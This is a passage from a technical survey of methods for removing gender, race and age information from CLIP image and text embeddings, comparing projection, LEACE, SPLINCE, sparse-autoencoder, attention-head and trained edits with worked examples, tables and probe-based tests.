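$$\delta-\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

which is zero only if w and δ are parallel. They usually aren't, because a classifier also gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary for unrelated reasons. Some of δ survives the round, and the next classifier finds it. Removing δ itself makes the averages equal in one step, which is enough to defeat linear classifiers on that data.

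*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on the same kind of word embeddings. A single projection along the difference in averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on a test of associations between names and topics such as career and family, but most of its effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so the extra rounds were changing the vectors in ways that the stated goal didn't require.

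INLP also assumes that the attribute is stored linearly. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance. An auditor may therefore miss a wrong assumption unless they try the right classifier. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and uses its gradient to move each vector towards the network's decision boundary between the groups, so the direction removed can differ between vectors.

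Another failure is that gender can remain predictable among, say, nurses even when it is unpredictable over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a variant meant to reduce this conditional leakage by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. It needs profession labels as well as gender labels.

For their projection method, Zhao and colleagues apply INLP to CLIP, training the classifiers on embeddings of FairFace photographs. They tune the number of directions removed, since removing directions until every linear classifier fails can take out wanted content along with the attribute.

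### Single coordinates

Two other methods look for the attribute in individual coordinates, the numbers that make up the vector. Lian and colleagues describe CLIP-clip, which ranks coordinates by mutual information with the attribute and cuts the highest-ranking ones. The mutual information between coordinate $x_j$ and attribute z is

$$I(x_j;z)=H(z)-H(z\mid x_j)$$

where H(z) is the uncertainty about a person's group and H(z | x_j) the uncertainty that remains once one knows the coordinate. It is zero if the coordinate reveals nothing.

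The other method, SFID, uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Zhao and colleagues describe a three-step procedure.

1. Train the forest to predict the attribute from the embeddings, and select the m coordinates on which its predictions depend most. The default is m = 100.
2. Collect the pictures for which the forest is least confident, and average each selected coordinate over them. These averages serve as neutral values.
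3. In every new embedding, overwrite the selected coordinates with the neutral values and leave the rest alone.

CLIP's loss gives a mathematical reason to doubt that single coordinates have their own meaning. The loss depends only on the cosines between image and text vectors. For any rotation R of the whole space, (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged but can mix every coordinate with the others. The loss therefore doesn't favour a space in which gender has its own coordinates. The optimiser still might, so the question needs an experiment.

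Zhao and colleagues ran that experiment on CLIP ViT-B/32, a small version whose embeddings have 512 coordinates. They trained separate forests for age, gender and race on FairFace and compared the 100 coordinates that each relied on most. They also trained a gender forest on FACET. Two random lists of 100 coordinates would share about 19.5 on average (100²/512).

| Lists compared | Coordinates shared | Expected by chance |
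|---|---|---|
| Age and gender, top 100 | 31 | 19.5 |
| Gender and race, top 100 | 37 | 19.5 |
| Age and race, top 100 | 20 | 19.5 |
| Age, gender and race, top 100 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Gender on FairFace and on FACET, top 100 | 40 | 19.5 |
| Gender on FairFace and on FACET, top 50 | 24 | 4.9 |

The overlap between age and race is no greater than chance, although Zhao and colleagues call the overlap between attributes severe. Chance overlap is still a problem for SFID, because overwriting 100 of 512 coordinates will change about a fifth of those that matter for any untargeted concept. Between gender and race, the overlap is more than a third.

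The top 50 gender coordinates from FairFace and FACET overlap about five times as much as they would by chance, so the strongest coordinates are partly stable. But about half of the top 50, and 60 of the top 100, change when the images change from cropped faces to whole scenes. Some of this change may be noise, since a forest's ranking also varies with the sample it is trained on. Comparing rankings from two halves of FairFace would provide a useful second baseline.

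A linear probe predicted gender almost as well after the SFID replacement as before it, which is the clearest sign that SFID misses most of the attribute. Gerych and colleagues also found that SFID reduced the target bias less than the other edits they tried.

CLIP-clip makes the same assumption about coordinates, yet it had the lowest skew of any method in Lian and colleagues' retrieval tests (0.117 on Flickr30K and 0.099 on COCO), with some loss of retrieval accuracy. Low skew is poor evidence that a method has found where the attribute is, because removing enough coordinates will weaken even a direction that runs through all of them.

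### Features of a sparse autoencoder

If neither coordinates nor a few directions separate gender from profession, a different description of the vector might. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding z as a long list of features h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from the list:

$$h=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(z-b)\big),\qquad \hat z=W_d\,h+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vector b so that ẑ stays close to z. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognisable thing. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that rebuilt embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, and that more than 120 features or concepts passed a check of their meaning.

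In *SEM*, Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) use the same type of autoencoder for sparse embedding modulation, which edits text embeddings. They trained the autoencoder, which has 16,384 features, on 8.5 million captions. They find the gender features using only prompts, 20 for each group and 328 neutral ones on varied subjects, and give each feature two scores.

- The bias score is high if prompts for one group activate the feature more than neutral prompts do and also more than prompts for the other groups do. The smaller of these two shares counts, so a feature for "person" in general scores low.
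- The content score is the share of neutral prompts that activate the feature less than the user's query does.

The two scores set a multiplier for feature j,

$$M_j=(1+S_{\text{content}}-S_{\text{bias}})^2$$

and the edited feature is $M_jh_j+(1-M_j)m_j$, where $m_j$ is its median over the neutral prompts. A feature with a bias score of 0.9 and a content score of 0.3 keeps 16% of its activation, and the neutral median supplies the rest. For "a female doctor", the content score of a female feature should itself be high, which puts the multiplier near 1. By this formula explicit queries should keep much of their gender without a separate gate.

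To test whether the features separate gender from profession, Guimard and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise 100 professions in prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor". They then trained another to guess the gender from the profession classifier's scores alone. If $a_p$ is the accuracy of that guess, $a$ the accuracy with the full features and $c$ chance, their disentanglement score is

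$$D=1-\frac{a_p-c}{a-c}$$

In the supplement to *SEM*, the accuracy $a_p$ for the smaller of two CLIP models falls from 92.3% with CLIP's embeddings to 80.0% with the autoencoder's features, which raises D from about 0.15 to 0.40. For race, the accuracy falls from 95.7% to 75.5%, where chance is 14.3%. The features separate profession from gender better than the embeddings do, but gender can still be predicted from the profession scores in four cases out of five. The test uses template sentences in which every profession is equally common in every group, so it provides little evidence about gender in photographs.

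Better separation did not reliably lead to less skew. The next table gives gender MaxSkew in the top 500 results for stereotype queries such as "a photo of a criminal". Apart from the neutral prompts, plain projection and this version of the autoencoder edit use only prompts that name the groups.

| Dataset and CLIP model | Unedited | Plain projection | Autoencoder edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, smaller | 0.346 | 0.521 | 0.277 |
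| FairFace, larger | 0.326 | 0.164 | 0.298 |
| UTKFace, smaller | 0.321 | 0.387 | 0.320 |
| UTKFace, larger | 0.185 | 0.220 | 0.201 |
| CelebA, smaller | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.496 |
| CelebA, larger | 0.536 | 0.355 | 0.481 |

The autoencoder edit and projection each produced the lower skew in three of the six comparisons, but the autoencoder edit was more consistent. It increased skew relative to unedited CLIP in one comparison, while projection did so in three.

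DebiasLens, the method in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, also edits image embeddings. Its autoencoder learns without demographic labels, but choosing which features to remove requires them. A feature qualifies for a group if it is active in at least 90% of that group's images and reaches that level in no other group. DebiasLens sets each group's most active qualifying feature to zero, rebuilds the embedding, and mixes 60% of the result with 40% of the original.

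As a control, the paper also reports results from switching off randomly chosen features instead. With the rebuilt image embedding used alone, switching off age features gave an age skew of 0.727, compared with 0.901 for random features. Switching off race features gave a race skew of 0.435, compared with 0.576. But switching off gender features gave a gender skew of 0.105, almost the same as the 0.106 for random features. Unedited CLIP had a gender skew of at least 0.198 on every type of query, so the skew fell substantially, but almost none of the reduction came from switching off gender features. It must have come from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, which was trained on face photographs and lost much of the embedding's other information. Accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes fell from 99.5% to 59.1%.

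The age features reduced gender skew to 0.092, more than the gender features did, and 40% of the age features leaned towards one gender. Without the random control, the gender result would have looked as if gender had been successfully located in the embedding.

### Attention heads

One can also look for the attribute inside the image encoder. In CLIP's transformer versions, each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the picture. Before rescaling, the image embedding is a sum of contributions from these heads and the other components, so one can change a single head's contribution and observe the effect. This approach assumes that a few heads contribute most of the information about the attribute.

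*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) uses labelled inputs to identify heads that encode demographic information. It then sets their output to zero or replaces it with a group prototype, and reports less gender and ethnicity bias with no loss of performance. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) identifies heads that carry a misleading cue and replaces each one's output with that head's average over the dataset. It also strengthens the class information in other heads.

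Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They compared the output of each of the encoder's 384 heads with text descriptions of occupations and demographic groups, and flagged those that leaned towards a group. They then replaced each flagged head's output with its average and classified 25,416 FACET pictures into 42 occupations. They measured bias by Cramér's V, which is 0 if predicted occupations don't depend on gender and 1 if they depend on it completely.

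Replacing four gender heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Replacing four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average. The effect is real but small, because about 95% of the measured bias remained.

The effect was much larger for some occupations. The unedited model classified only 13.4% of female doctors as doctors and 78.2% as nurses. Replacing one attention head in the final layer raised the share classified correctly to 26.3%, and replacing all four raised it to 29.6%. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the edit also made the model classify more nurses as doctors.

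The random control is weaker than it looks. From 2,400 combinations of thresholds for flagging heads, Yasser and colleagues chose the one that gave the lowest V on the test pictures without reducing accuracy, but they did no similar search when choosing the random heads.

Replacing the three heads flagged for age lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222, so either age is spread more widely through the encoder or the text descriptions are a poor way to locate it. The final-layer head that mattered most for gender was also flagged for age. Replacing it slightly increased age bias among security guards, raising V from 0.238 to 0.252.

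## Removing the attribute by projection, erasure or rotation

Once the attribute subspace is known, an edit can delete the part of an embedding that lies in it, shrink that part, overwrite it with a neutral value, or replace it with something equally close to every group. Most of these edits have short formulas, so one can work out exactly what each guarantees. Some guarantees hold for a single query, and others only for averages over a dataset.

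A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose an embedding has just three coordinates, for gender, occupation and setting, and positive gender values mean male. The query "a doctor" and the two group prompts are

$$q=(0.3,\ 0.9,\ 0.316),\qquad m=(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0),\qquad f=(-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

where m stands for "a male doctor" and f for "a female doctor". All three have length 1. The query's cosine similarity is 0.90 with m and 0.54 with f, so it leans male.

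### Orthogonal projection

Put the vectors that define the attribute subspace side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The part of an embedding z that lies in their span is the combination Ac that comes closest to z. Minimising ‖z − Ac‖² gives the equation AᵀAc = Aᵀz, so c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz. Subtracting Ac from z leaves Pz, where

$$P=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

The inverse exists as long as no column of A is a linear combination of the others. Since PA = 0, the edited vector is orthogonal to every column of A, and it is the closest such vector to z. Projection guarantees only these two properties. Images affect P only if someone used them to choose A.

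The obvious choice of columns, the group prompts themselves, can remove more than gender. In the example, m and f together span the plane of gender and occupation, so the projection removes "doctor" along with gender and leaves (0, 0, 0.316). A search with this vector would rank pictures by setting alone.

Lian and colleagues describe this problem, in which the subspace also contains content that the user wants to keep, and they address it by using only the differences between group prompts. A query u is equally similar to both prompts when u·m = u·f, or u·(m − f) = 0. It therefore only has to be at right angles to m − f = (1.2, 0, 0). Projecting this difference out of the query gives (0, 0.9, 0.316), or (0, 0.943, 0.331) after rescaling to length 1. The query still means "doctor", and its cosine similarity with each prompt is now 0.755.

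Lian and colleagues attribute the contaminated version to *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, but that paper's gender prompts, "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", mention no profession. Projecting out their span shouldn't delete "doctor" outright, but it does delete whatever the two prompts share. That presumably includes being a photograph and showing a person, and some of that is also necessary in a query for a doctor.

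Subtracting the embeddings of two prompts isolates gender only if the embeddings differ in nothing else. If CLIP places "a female doctor" a little closer to "nurse" than it places "a male doctor", the difference also contains some information about occupation, and the projection removes that too.

### Calibrated projection

A handful of prompts gives a noisy estimate of the attribute subspace. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* therefore adjusts the projection with pairs of texts that should mean the same once gender has gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Let P₀ be the projection built from the generic prompts and S the set of pairs, with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$. The calibrated matrix minimises

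$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\lambda\;\underset{(i,j)\in S}{\text{mean}}\;\|P(z_i-z_j)\|^2$$

The first term keeps P near the original projection, and the second pulls the members of each pair together. To solve it, write D for the average of $(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j)^{\top}$ over the pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives P − P₀ + λPD = 0, and so

$$P^{*}=P_0\,(I+\lambda D)^{-1}$$

The factor on the right shrinks each direction according to how much the pairs differ along it. A direction in which D has the value d is multiplied by 1/(1 + λd). With λ = 1,000 and the single pair m and f, d is 1.2² = 1.44 for gender and zero for the other two axes. The gender coordinate of the query falls from 0.3 to 0.0002, and the other coordinates stay the same. When λ is large, applying this factor is nearly the same as projecting out the difference.

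The paper also proves that the factor on its own finds the vector closest to the query among those with nearly equal similarity to both members of every pair. This is very close to Lian and colleagues' definition of fairness. But the full formula then applies P₀, which deletes the span of the generic prompts whatever the calibration did. Calibration can remove more of the attribute than P₀ does, but it can't restore content that P₀ removes.

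### Linear erasure with LEACE

Unlike the two projections above, which start from texts, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) starts from a set of embeddings X with group labels Z. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of Z from X can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all groups have the same average embedding.

One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that classifiers usually minimise, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is at least its loss on the group's average embedding. If every group has the same average embedding, the predictor does no better than if it gave everyone its output at that point, which is a constant guess. For the converse, suppose a constant guess is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss is then zero at that guess, which implies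 that the groups' average embeddings are equal.

Equal averages also mean that no coordinate of the embeddings covaries with the labels. An edit of the form r(x) = Px + b turns the covariance matrix Σ_XZ into PΣ_XZ, so it secures linear guardedness if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this. For two groups, the projection along the difference δ between their averages is one of them. LEACE is the edit that also minimises the mean squared change to the embeddings:

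$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average embedding, W is the whitening matrix (the inverse square root of the embeddings' covariance matrix Σ), W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. Whitening rescales and mixes the coordinates so that every direction has the same variance and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

Whitening comes first because embedding coordinates are usually correlated. If an edit deletes one coordinate, the remaining ones may still predict part of what it deleted, including a part unrelated to the attribute. Deleting that part changes the embeddings more than necessary. After whitening, the part that an orthogonal projection removes is uncorrelated with the rest, so it contains nothing harmless that could be restored from the remaining coordinates.

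For two groups, and if Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE measures the attribute with the weights Σ⁻¹δ, the weights of a standard linear classifier (linear discriminant analysis), and then subtracts along δ. These two directions generally differ, so LEACE is an oblique projection, not an orthogonal one. *LEACE* also shows that the same edit is optimal for every squared distance defined by an inner product.

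In the example, suppose all coordinates average zero over the data and only the gender coordinate covaries with the gender labels. Suppose also that the gender and occupation coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because white coats shift a picture slightly along the gender axis regardless of who wears them. Orthogonal projection would set the gender coordinate to zero. LEACE keeps the part of that coordinate unrelated to the gender labels, which is 0.2 times the occupation coordinate, so the query becomes (0.18, 0.9, 0.316). Its dot product is still 0.83 with "a male doctor" and 0.61 with "a female doctor".

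That is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which is about the dataset. If LEACE edits the picture vectors, pictures of men and pictures of women get the same average score for any fixed query, because the score is a dot product and therefore linear in the picture vector. The guarantee does not make any one text equally similar to two others. It also doesn't extend to text embeddings if the edit was fitted on pictures, and rescaling the edited vectors to length 1 can disturb the equality slightly. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the attribute.

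### Keeping what a task needs

The smallest change to the embeddings isn't necessarily the least harmful one. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, some of what LEACE removes will help to recognise nurses. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Besides gender labels Z, their method SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version) takes task labels Y, such as professions. It minimises the same mean squared change subject to two constraints:

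$$P\Sigma_{XZ}=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}$$

The first is LEACE's condition. The second keeps the covariance between embeddings and task labels exactly as it was. The solution is again an oblique projection:

$$P=W^{+}V(U^{\top}V)^{-1}U^{\top}W$$

The columns of U span the whitened directions that don't covary with the attribute. The columns of V span the whitened directions that covary with the task and those that covary with neither the task nor the attribute. No solution exists if a direction that covaries with the task lies entirely within the attribute directions, because the edit would have to both delete and preserve it.

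In the example, suppose that gender labels again covary only with the gender coordinate. Labels for "doctor" covary with the gender and occupation coordinates in the ratio 1 to 3, because most doctors in the data are men. The setting coordinate is uncorrelated with the rest. SPLINCE must then delete the direction (1, 0, 0) and preserve (0.3, 0.9, 0), so it replaces each embedding's gender coordinate with a third of its occupation coordinate. The query's occupation coordinate is 0.9 and its gender coordinate is already 0.3, so the edit doesn't change it. The edited data are linearly guarded, yet the unedited prompt "a male doctor" is as close to the query as before. If the edit is also applied to the prompts, both prompts become (0.267, 0.8, 0) and are equally close to the query.

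Holstege and colleagues also prove a limit on where SPLINCE can help. If two projections delete the same directions, a new linear classifier trained on the edited embeddings without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. LEACE, SPLINCE and projection along δ are interchangeable in that setting, but they differ when the classifier is regularised or fixed in advance. The choice should therefore matter for zero-shot classification with CLIP, which uses text embeddings as fixed classifier weights. However, Holstege and colleagues developed SPLINCE mainly for language models, and their main tests used biographies and sentences about occupations.

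### Adding a neutral mean back

The subspace projection of Zhao and colleagues, SPD, takes its directions from the repeated classifiers of INLP. After projecting them out, it fills the gap with a neutral value. If the rows of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the removed subspace, then

$$x''=(I-U^{\top}U)\,x+U^{\top}U\,\bar x$$

where x̄ is the average embedding of the pictures whose group a random forest finds hardest to predict. If U contains only the gender axis and x̄ has a gender coordinate of 0.05, the example query becomes (0.05, 0.9, 0.316).

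Adding back the mean's component in the removed subspace gives every edited vector the same component there, so the added term can't distinguish one person from another. Zhao and colleagues argue that it keeps embeddings in the region where real ones lie. If texts and pictures go through the same projection, the added term is perpendicular to everything that remains and raises every dot product by the same amount, so it can change a search ranking only by changing the vector lengths that cosine similarity divides by. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, adding the mean raised zero-shot accuracy by 0.25 to 1.3 points and left the difference between groups almost unchanged.

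The method guarantees linear guardedness only if INLP runs until a linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute. Zhao and colleagues stop at five directions in their main experiments, so those results lack this guarantee.

### A compromise with a bound on the damage

Lian and colleagues start from the differences between group prompts but remove only part of the component along them. Let e be the original embedding, with length 1. Let a be the length of its component in the attribute subspace and b the length of the rest, so a² + b² = 1. They look for a new unit vector u whose attribute component has length α, somewhere between 0 (full removal) and a (no edit). Two quantities pull in opposite directions:

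- the leakage, α, which grows as the edit leaves more of the attribute;
- the self-utility loss, 1 − u·e = 1 − αa − b√(1 − α²), which falls as u gets closer to the original.

The leakage can be at most a, and the loss at most 1 − b. The solution is the point at which both are the same fraction of their maximum:

$$\frac{\alpha}{a}=\frac{1-\alpha a-b\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}{1-b}$$

With E = a + (1 − b)/a, this becomes αE = 1 − b√(1 − α²). Squaring gives a quadratic equation, whose smaller root is

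$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{E-b\sqrt{E^2-a^2}}{E^2+b^2}$$

For the query, a = 0.3 and b = 0.954, which gives α* = 0.116 and the edited vector (0.116, 0.937, 0.329). Its cosine similarity is 0.82 with "a male doctor" and 0.68 with "a female doctor", so the gap has shrunk from 0.36 to 0.14, or 39% of its former size. The formula has no adjustable setting, and this fraction hardly depends on the embedding. It is about 38% when the attribute component is small and never exceeds 50%. The edit therefore leaves more than a third of the measured attribute in place by design, which helps explain why explicit prompts still worked so well after it in image generation.

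The method's selling point is a bound on lost utility. For a single embedding the bound is informative. The edited query has a cosine similarity of 0.982 with the original, compared with 0.954 after full removal of the difference. For a text and an image together, Lian and colleagues prove that

$$\left|u_I\cdot u_T-e_I\cdot e_T\right|\le\sqrt{2\ell_I}+\sqrt{2\ell_T}$$

where $\ell_I$ and $\ell_T$ are the self-utility losses of the image and the text. This follows because two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 1 − ℓ are √(2ℓ) apart, and the dot product can't change by more than the two distances combined.

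The square roots make this second bound very loose. The query's loss is 0.018, and if a picture lost the same amount, the bound would allow their similarity to change by 0.38. A difference of 0.02 can determine which label CLIP gives an image. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the right picture stays ahead of the wrong ones, and any evidence that search still works has to come from experiments. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the bound covers similarity in the embedding space and not task measures such as Recall@K or the F1 score, a common summary of classification accuracy.

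### Rotation

Projection shortens a vector, and rescaling it to length 1 then enlarges everything that remains. In the example, deleting both group prompts and rescaling raises the setting coordinate from 0.316 to 1. WRING, the rotation method of Gerych and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the deleted component with a neutral one of the same length. If Π_A = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ is the projection onto the span of the group vectors, the edited query is

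$$v'=v-\Pi_A v+\|\Pi_A v\|\,w$$

The vector w has length 1, lies in the span of the group vectors, and has the same dot product with each of them. To find it, write w = Ac. Equal dot products mean that AᵀAc is a multiple of **1**, the vector of ones, so c is a multiple of (AᵀA)⁻¹**1** and

$$w=\frac{A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\|A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\mathbf 1\|}$$

The group vectors should have length 1, so that equal dot products mean equal cosines. For m and f, w is (0, 1, 0), which is the "doctor" content they share. The query's component in their span is (0.3, 0.9, 0), with length 0.949, so the result is (0, 0.949, 0.316). This result has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.759 with both prompts, and its setting coordinate is unchanged.

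The guarantee is that the edited query is equally similar to every group vector, and that its similarity to anything perpendicular to all of them stays exactly the same. It does not cover concepts that overlap with the group vectors. In this example, WRING and the difference-only projection produce edited queries less than one degree apart, so most of WRING's advantage is over the contaminated projection.

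WRING moves everything in the attribute subspace onto a single line and keeps only the length. The word "rotation" could mislead, because WRING does not turn all vectors by a common angle. Both "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" become (0, 1, 0), so explicit queries lose their gender, as they do under full projection. The edit can also add content. For example, the vector (0.949, 0, 0.316), which is strongly male and has no occupation, would become identical to the edited doctor query.

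WRING also needs group vectors that are linearly independent. If two of them point in opposite directions, the only vector in their span equally similar to both is zero, so w doesn't exist. Average pictures of men and women avoid this problem because they have so much in common. When Gerych and colleagues use texts, however, they subtract neutral prompts from the group prompts, which removes much of what the groups share. The direction of w may then depend on the little that remains, which could be one reason text directions worked less well in their experiments.

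### Fitting the edit to each query

A single gender direction may not suit every query, because the difference between a male and a female nurse may not be the same as the difference between a baby boy and a baby girl. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, computes a new edit for each query as it arrives.

1. A language model with seven billion parameters writes a version of the query for each group, such as "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse".
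2. The program subtracts the original query's embedding from each of these, adds generic group prompts, and projects the query away from all of the resulting directions.
3. From a reference set of pictures with group labels, it selects the 100 pictures in each group that best match the projected query.
4. It moves the query by the smallest amount that makes it equally similar, on average, to the selected pictures of each group.

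For two groups, subtracting the query from each version in step 2 gives two directions, but the difference between the groups is only one direction. The extra direction reflects whatever else the inserted words changed, and the projection removes that too.

For two groups, step 4 has a closed form. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average embeddings of the selected pictures and z′ the query after step 2. Rearranging the formula in *BendVLM* gives, before rescaling to length 1,

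$$z^{*}=z'-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot z'}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

BendVLM also projects along a difference between averages, but it averages only the pictures nearest to the query instead of all pictures of men and all pictures of women.

Step 4 can matter even when the query is already equally similar to both group prompts. In the example, suppose step 2 has produced such a query, (0, 0.943, 0.331). The selected pictures of male doctors average (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) and those of female doctors (−0.3, 0.7, 0.4), so the women appear in more typical medical settings. The query's average similarity is 0.73 to the men and 0.79 to the women. Step 4 makes these averages equal by changing the query to (0.078, 0.947, 0.313), which is slightly closer to the male prompt than to the female one.

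BendVLM therefore makes a query equally similar to the selected reference pictures of each group, but it does not ensure equal similarity to texts. The equality may also not hold for the collection that a user searches. Gerych, Zhang and colleagues took the reference pictures and the searched collection from two halves of the same dataset, which favours the method. With more than two groups, step 4 needs a numerical solver. The method also assumes that queries do not mention the attribute. Its developers suggest using a language model or a word list to detect queries that do, and leaving those unedited.

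### Edits that need training

The remaining methods replace the formula with a trained component and leave CLIP's weights unchanged. They are more flexible, but their results depend on the training data and on how well the training went.

Berg and colleagues add two learned vectors before the word vectors of every text query. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict the group of the person in a picture from the picture's similarity to ten descriptions, such as "a photo of a smart person", and adjust the learned vectors to make those predictions fail. Giving every picture the same score for every text would meet this goal but make the model useless, so they also train with CLIP's contrastive loss on captioned photographs. Image classification and retrieval scores fell by up to 25% with the adversarial goal alone, but barely changed when the contrastive loss was added. The method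 needs pictures with group labels as well as captioned pictures, but it trains only a few thousand parameters.

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, edit the image embeddings. They first train a classifier for race, gender and age on FairFace and freeze it. Then they train one linear layer, whose output is added to the embedding to confuse that classifier. The loss has three terms, meant to keep the edited embedding close to the original, lower the classifier's highest probability, and raise its error on the true label. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) points out that the result is sensitive to the weights of these terms and to other training settings. Because the classifier is frozen, a new classifier might still find the attribute even when the original one fails.

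Seth and colleagues justify the linear layer with an experiment on 10,000 pairs of pictures, each pair made up of one picture of a woman and one of a man. A linear regression predicted the difference between the embeddings of the texts "photo of a woman" and "photo of a man" from the difference between the picture embeddings, with a relative error below one in a million. But the text difference is the same vector for every pair. A regression with a constant term could predict it perfectly without using the pictures, so the low error is poor evidence that gender can be separated linearly.

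*FairerCLIP* (2024) edits both text and image embeddings. According to Lian and colleagues, it trains an edit that minimises a measure of statistical dependence between embeddings and attributes. The edit can be nonlinear, so it may remove information that projection misses. However, the method needs to know the classes in advance. *BendVLM* notes that a query about a new class requires retraining, which makes the method impractical for open-ended search.

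Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that editing texts and pictures separately damages the match between them, because the two contain different biases. In their tests, CLIP's picture embeddings linked men with careers and women with family, while its text embeddings were most clearly biased about race and about gender and science. Their module estimates the biased part of each embedding and subtracts it. One loss makes the estimated parts of a matching text and picture similar. Another swaps the group word in a text, for example "male" for "female", and trains the edited versions to match the same pictures. The group labels come from FairFace or UTKFace. Most of the debiasing came from the swapping loss. Gender MaxSkew on FairFace was 0.218 for unedited CLIP, 0.167 without the swapping loss and 0.080 with it.

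### Requirements and guarantees

In the table, "none" under labels means the method needs no labelled images, although someone still has to name the groups. Computing averages, covariances or a closed-form solution doesn't count as training.

| Method | Labels | Training | Embeddings edited | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | None if the directions come from prompts | No | Usually texts | Right angles to every chosen direction |
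| Calibrated projection | None | No | Texts | Right angles to the generic group prompts; paired prompts end up close together |
| LEACE | Attribute | No | Whichever it was fitted on | No linear predictor beats a constant guess on the fitted data; smallest mean squared change |
| SPLINCE | Attribute and task | No | Whichever it was fitted on | Linear guardedness, with the covariance between embeddings and task labels unchanged |
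| SPD | Attribute | Small classifiers | Texts, pictures or both | Same value for everyone in the removed directions; linear guardedness only if INLP runs to the end |
| Lian and colleagues | None | No, but a language model writes the prompts | Texts, pictures or both | Bounded change in cosine similarity; at least 38% of the attribute component stays |
| WRING | None with text directions, attribute with picture directions | No | Text queries | Equal similarity to every group vector; no change relative to perpendicular directions |
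| BendVLM | Attribute, for reference pictures | No, but a language model runs for each query | Text queries | Equal average similarity to the selected reference pictures of each group |
| Adversarial prompts | Attribute, plus captioned pictures | Yes | Texts | None |
| DeAR | Attribute | Yes | Pictures | None |
| FairerCLIP | Attribute | Yes, again for each new class | Both | No bound on lost utility |
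| Joint removal | Attribute | Yes | Both | None |

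## Testing whether the attribute is gone

The usual way to check whether edited embeddings still reveal the attribute is to train a probe on them, using known group labels, and see whether it predicts the group better than chance. If it does, the attribute is still there. Failure to do so is weaker evidence that the attribute is gone, because another kind of probe might succeed, or the same probe might succeed among people with the same job.

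Probes can test an edit only on vectors that the edit changed. If a search service edits only its text queries, a probe on its image vectors will score exactly as before. The tests below therefore matter most for edited vectors that somebody stores, shares or feeds to a classifier.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied several such tests to embeddings that they had edited with LEACE. Their larger experiment used ordered pairs of labels from CelebA. In each pair, one label was the task the embeddings should still support, such as "smiling", and the other was the attribute to erase, such as "high cheekbones". They chose 100 pairs in advance and kept the 85 for which every combination of the two labels had enough test pictures.

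The embeddings came from the image encoders of two similar vision-language models, CLIP and SigLIP, and from two models trained on images alone, DINOv2 and MAE. No one pictured in the images used to fit the eraser appeared in those used to train or test the probes for detecting the attribute. All scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

### Four probes, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test trains and scores a linear probe on the same embeddings that the eraser was fitted to. After LEACE, this probe scored exactly 0.5 for every pair and every encoder. No other result was possible, because the best linear probe on these data under the usual logistic loss now gives every picture the same score, which makes every comparison a tie. The result therefore only confirms that the code works. *LEACE* points out that three older methods (spectral attribute removal, mean projection and Fair PCA) give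 the same guarantee with suitable settings, so the test is just as uninformative for them.

It can still expose linear signal left by edits that lack the guarantee, such as SFID or the projection of Zhao and colleagues.

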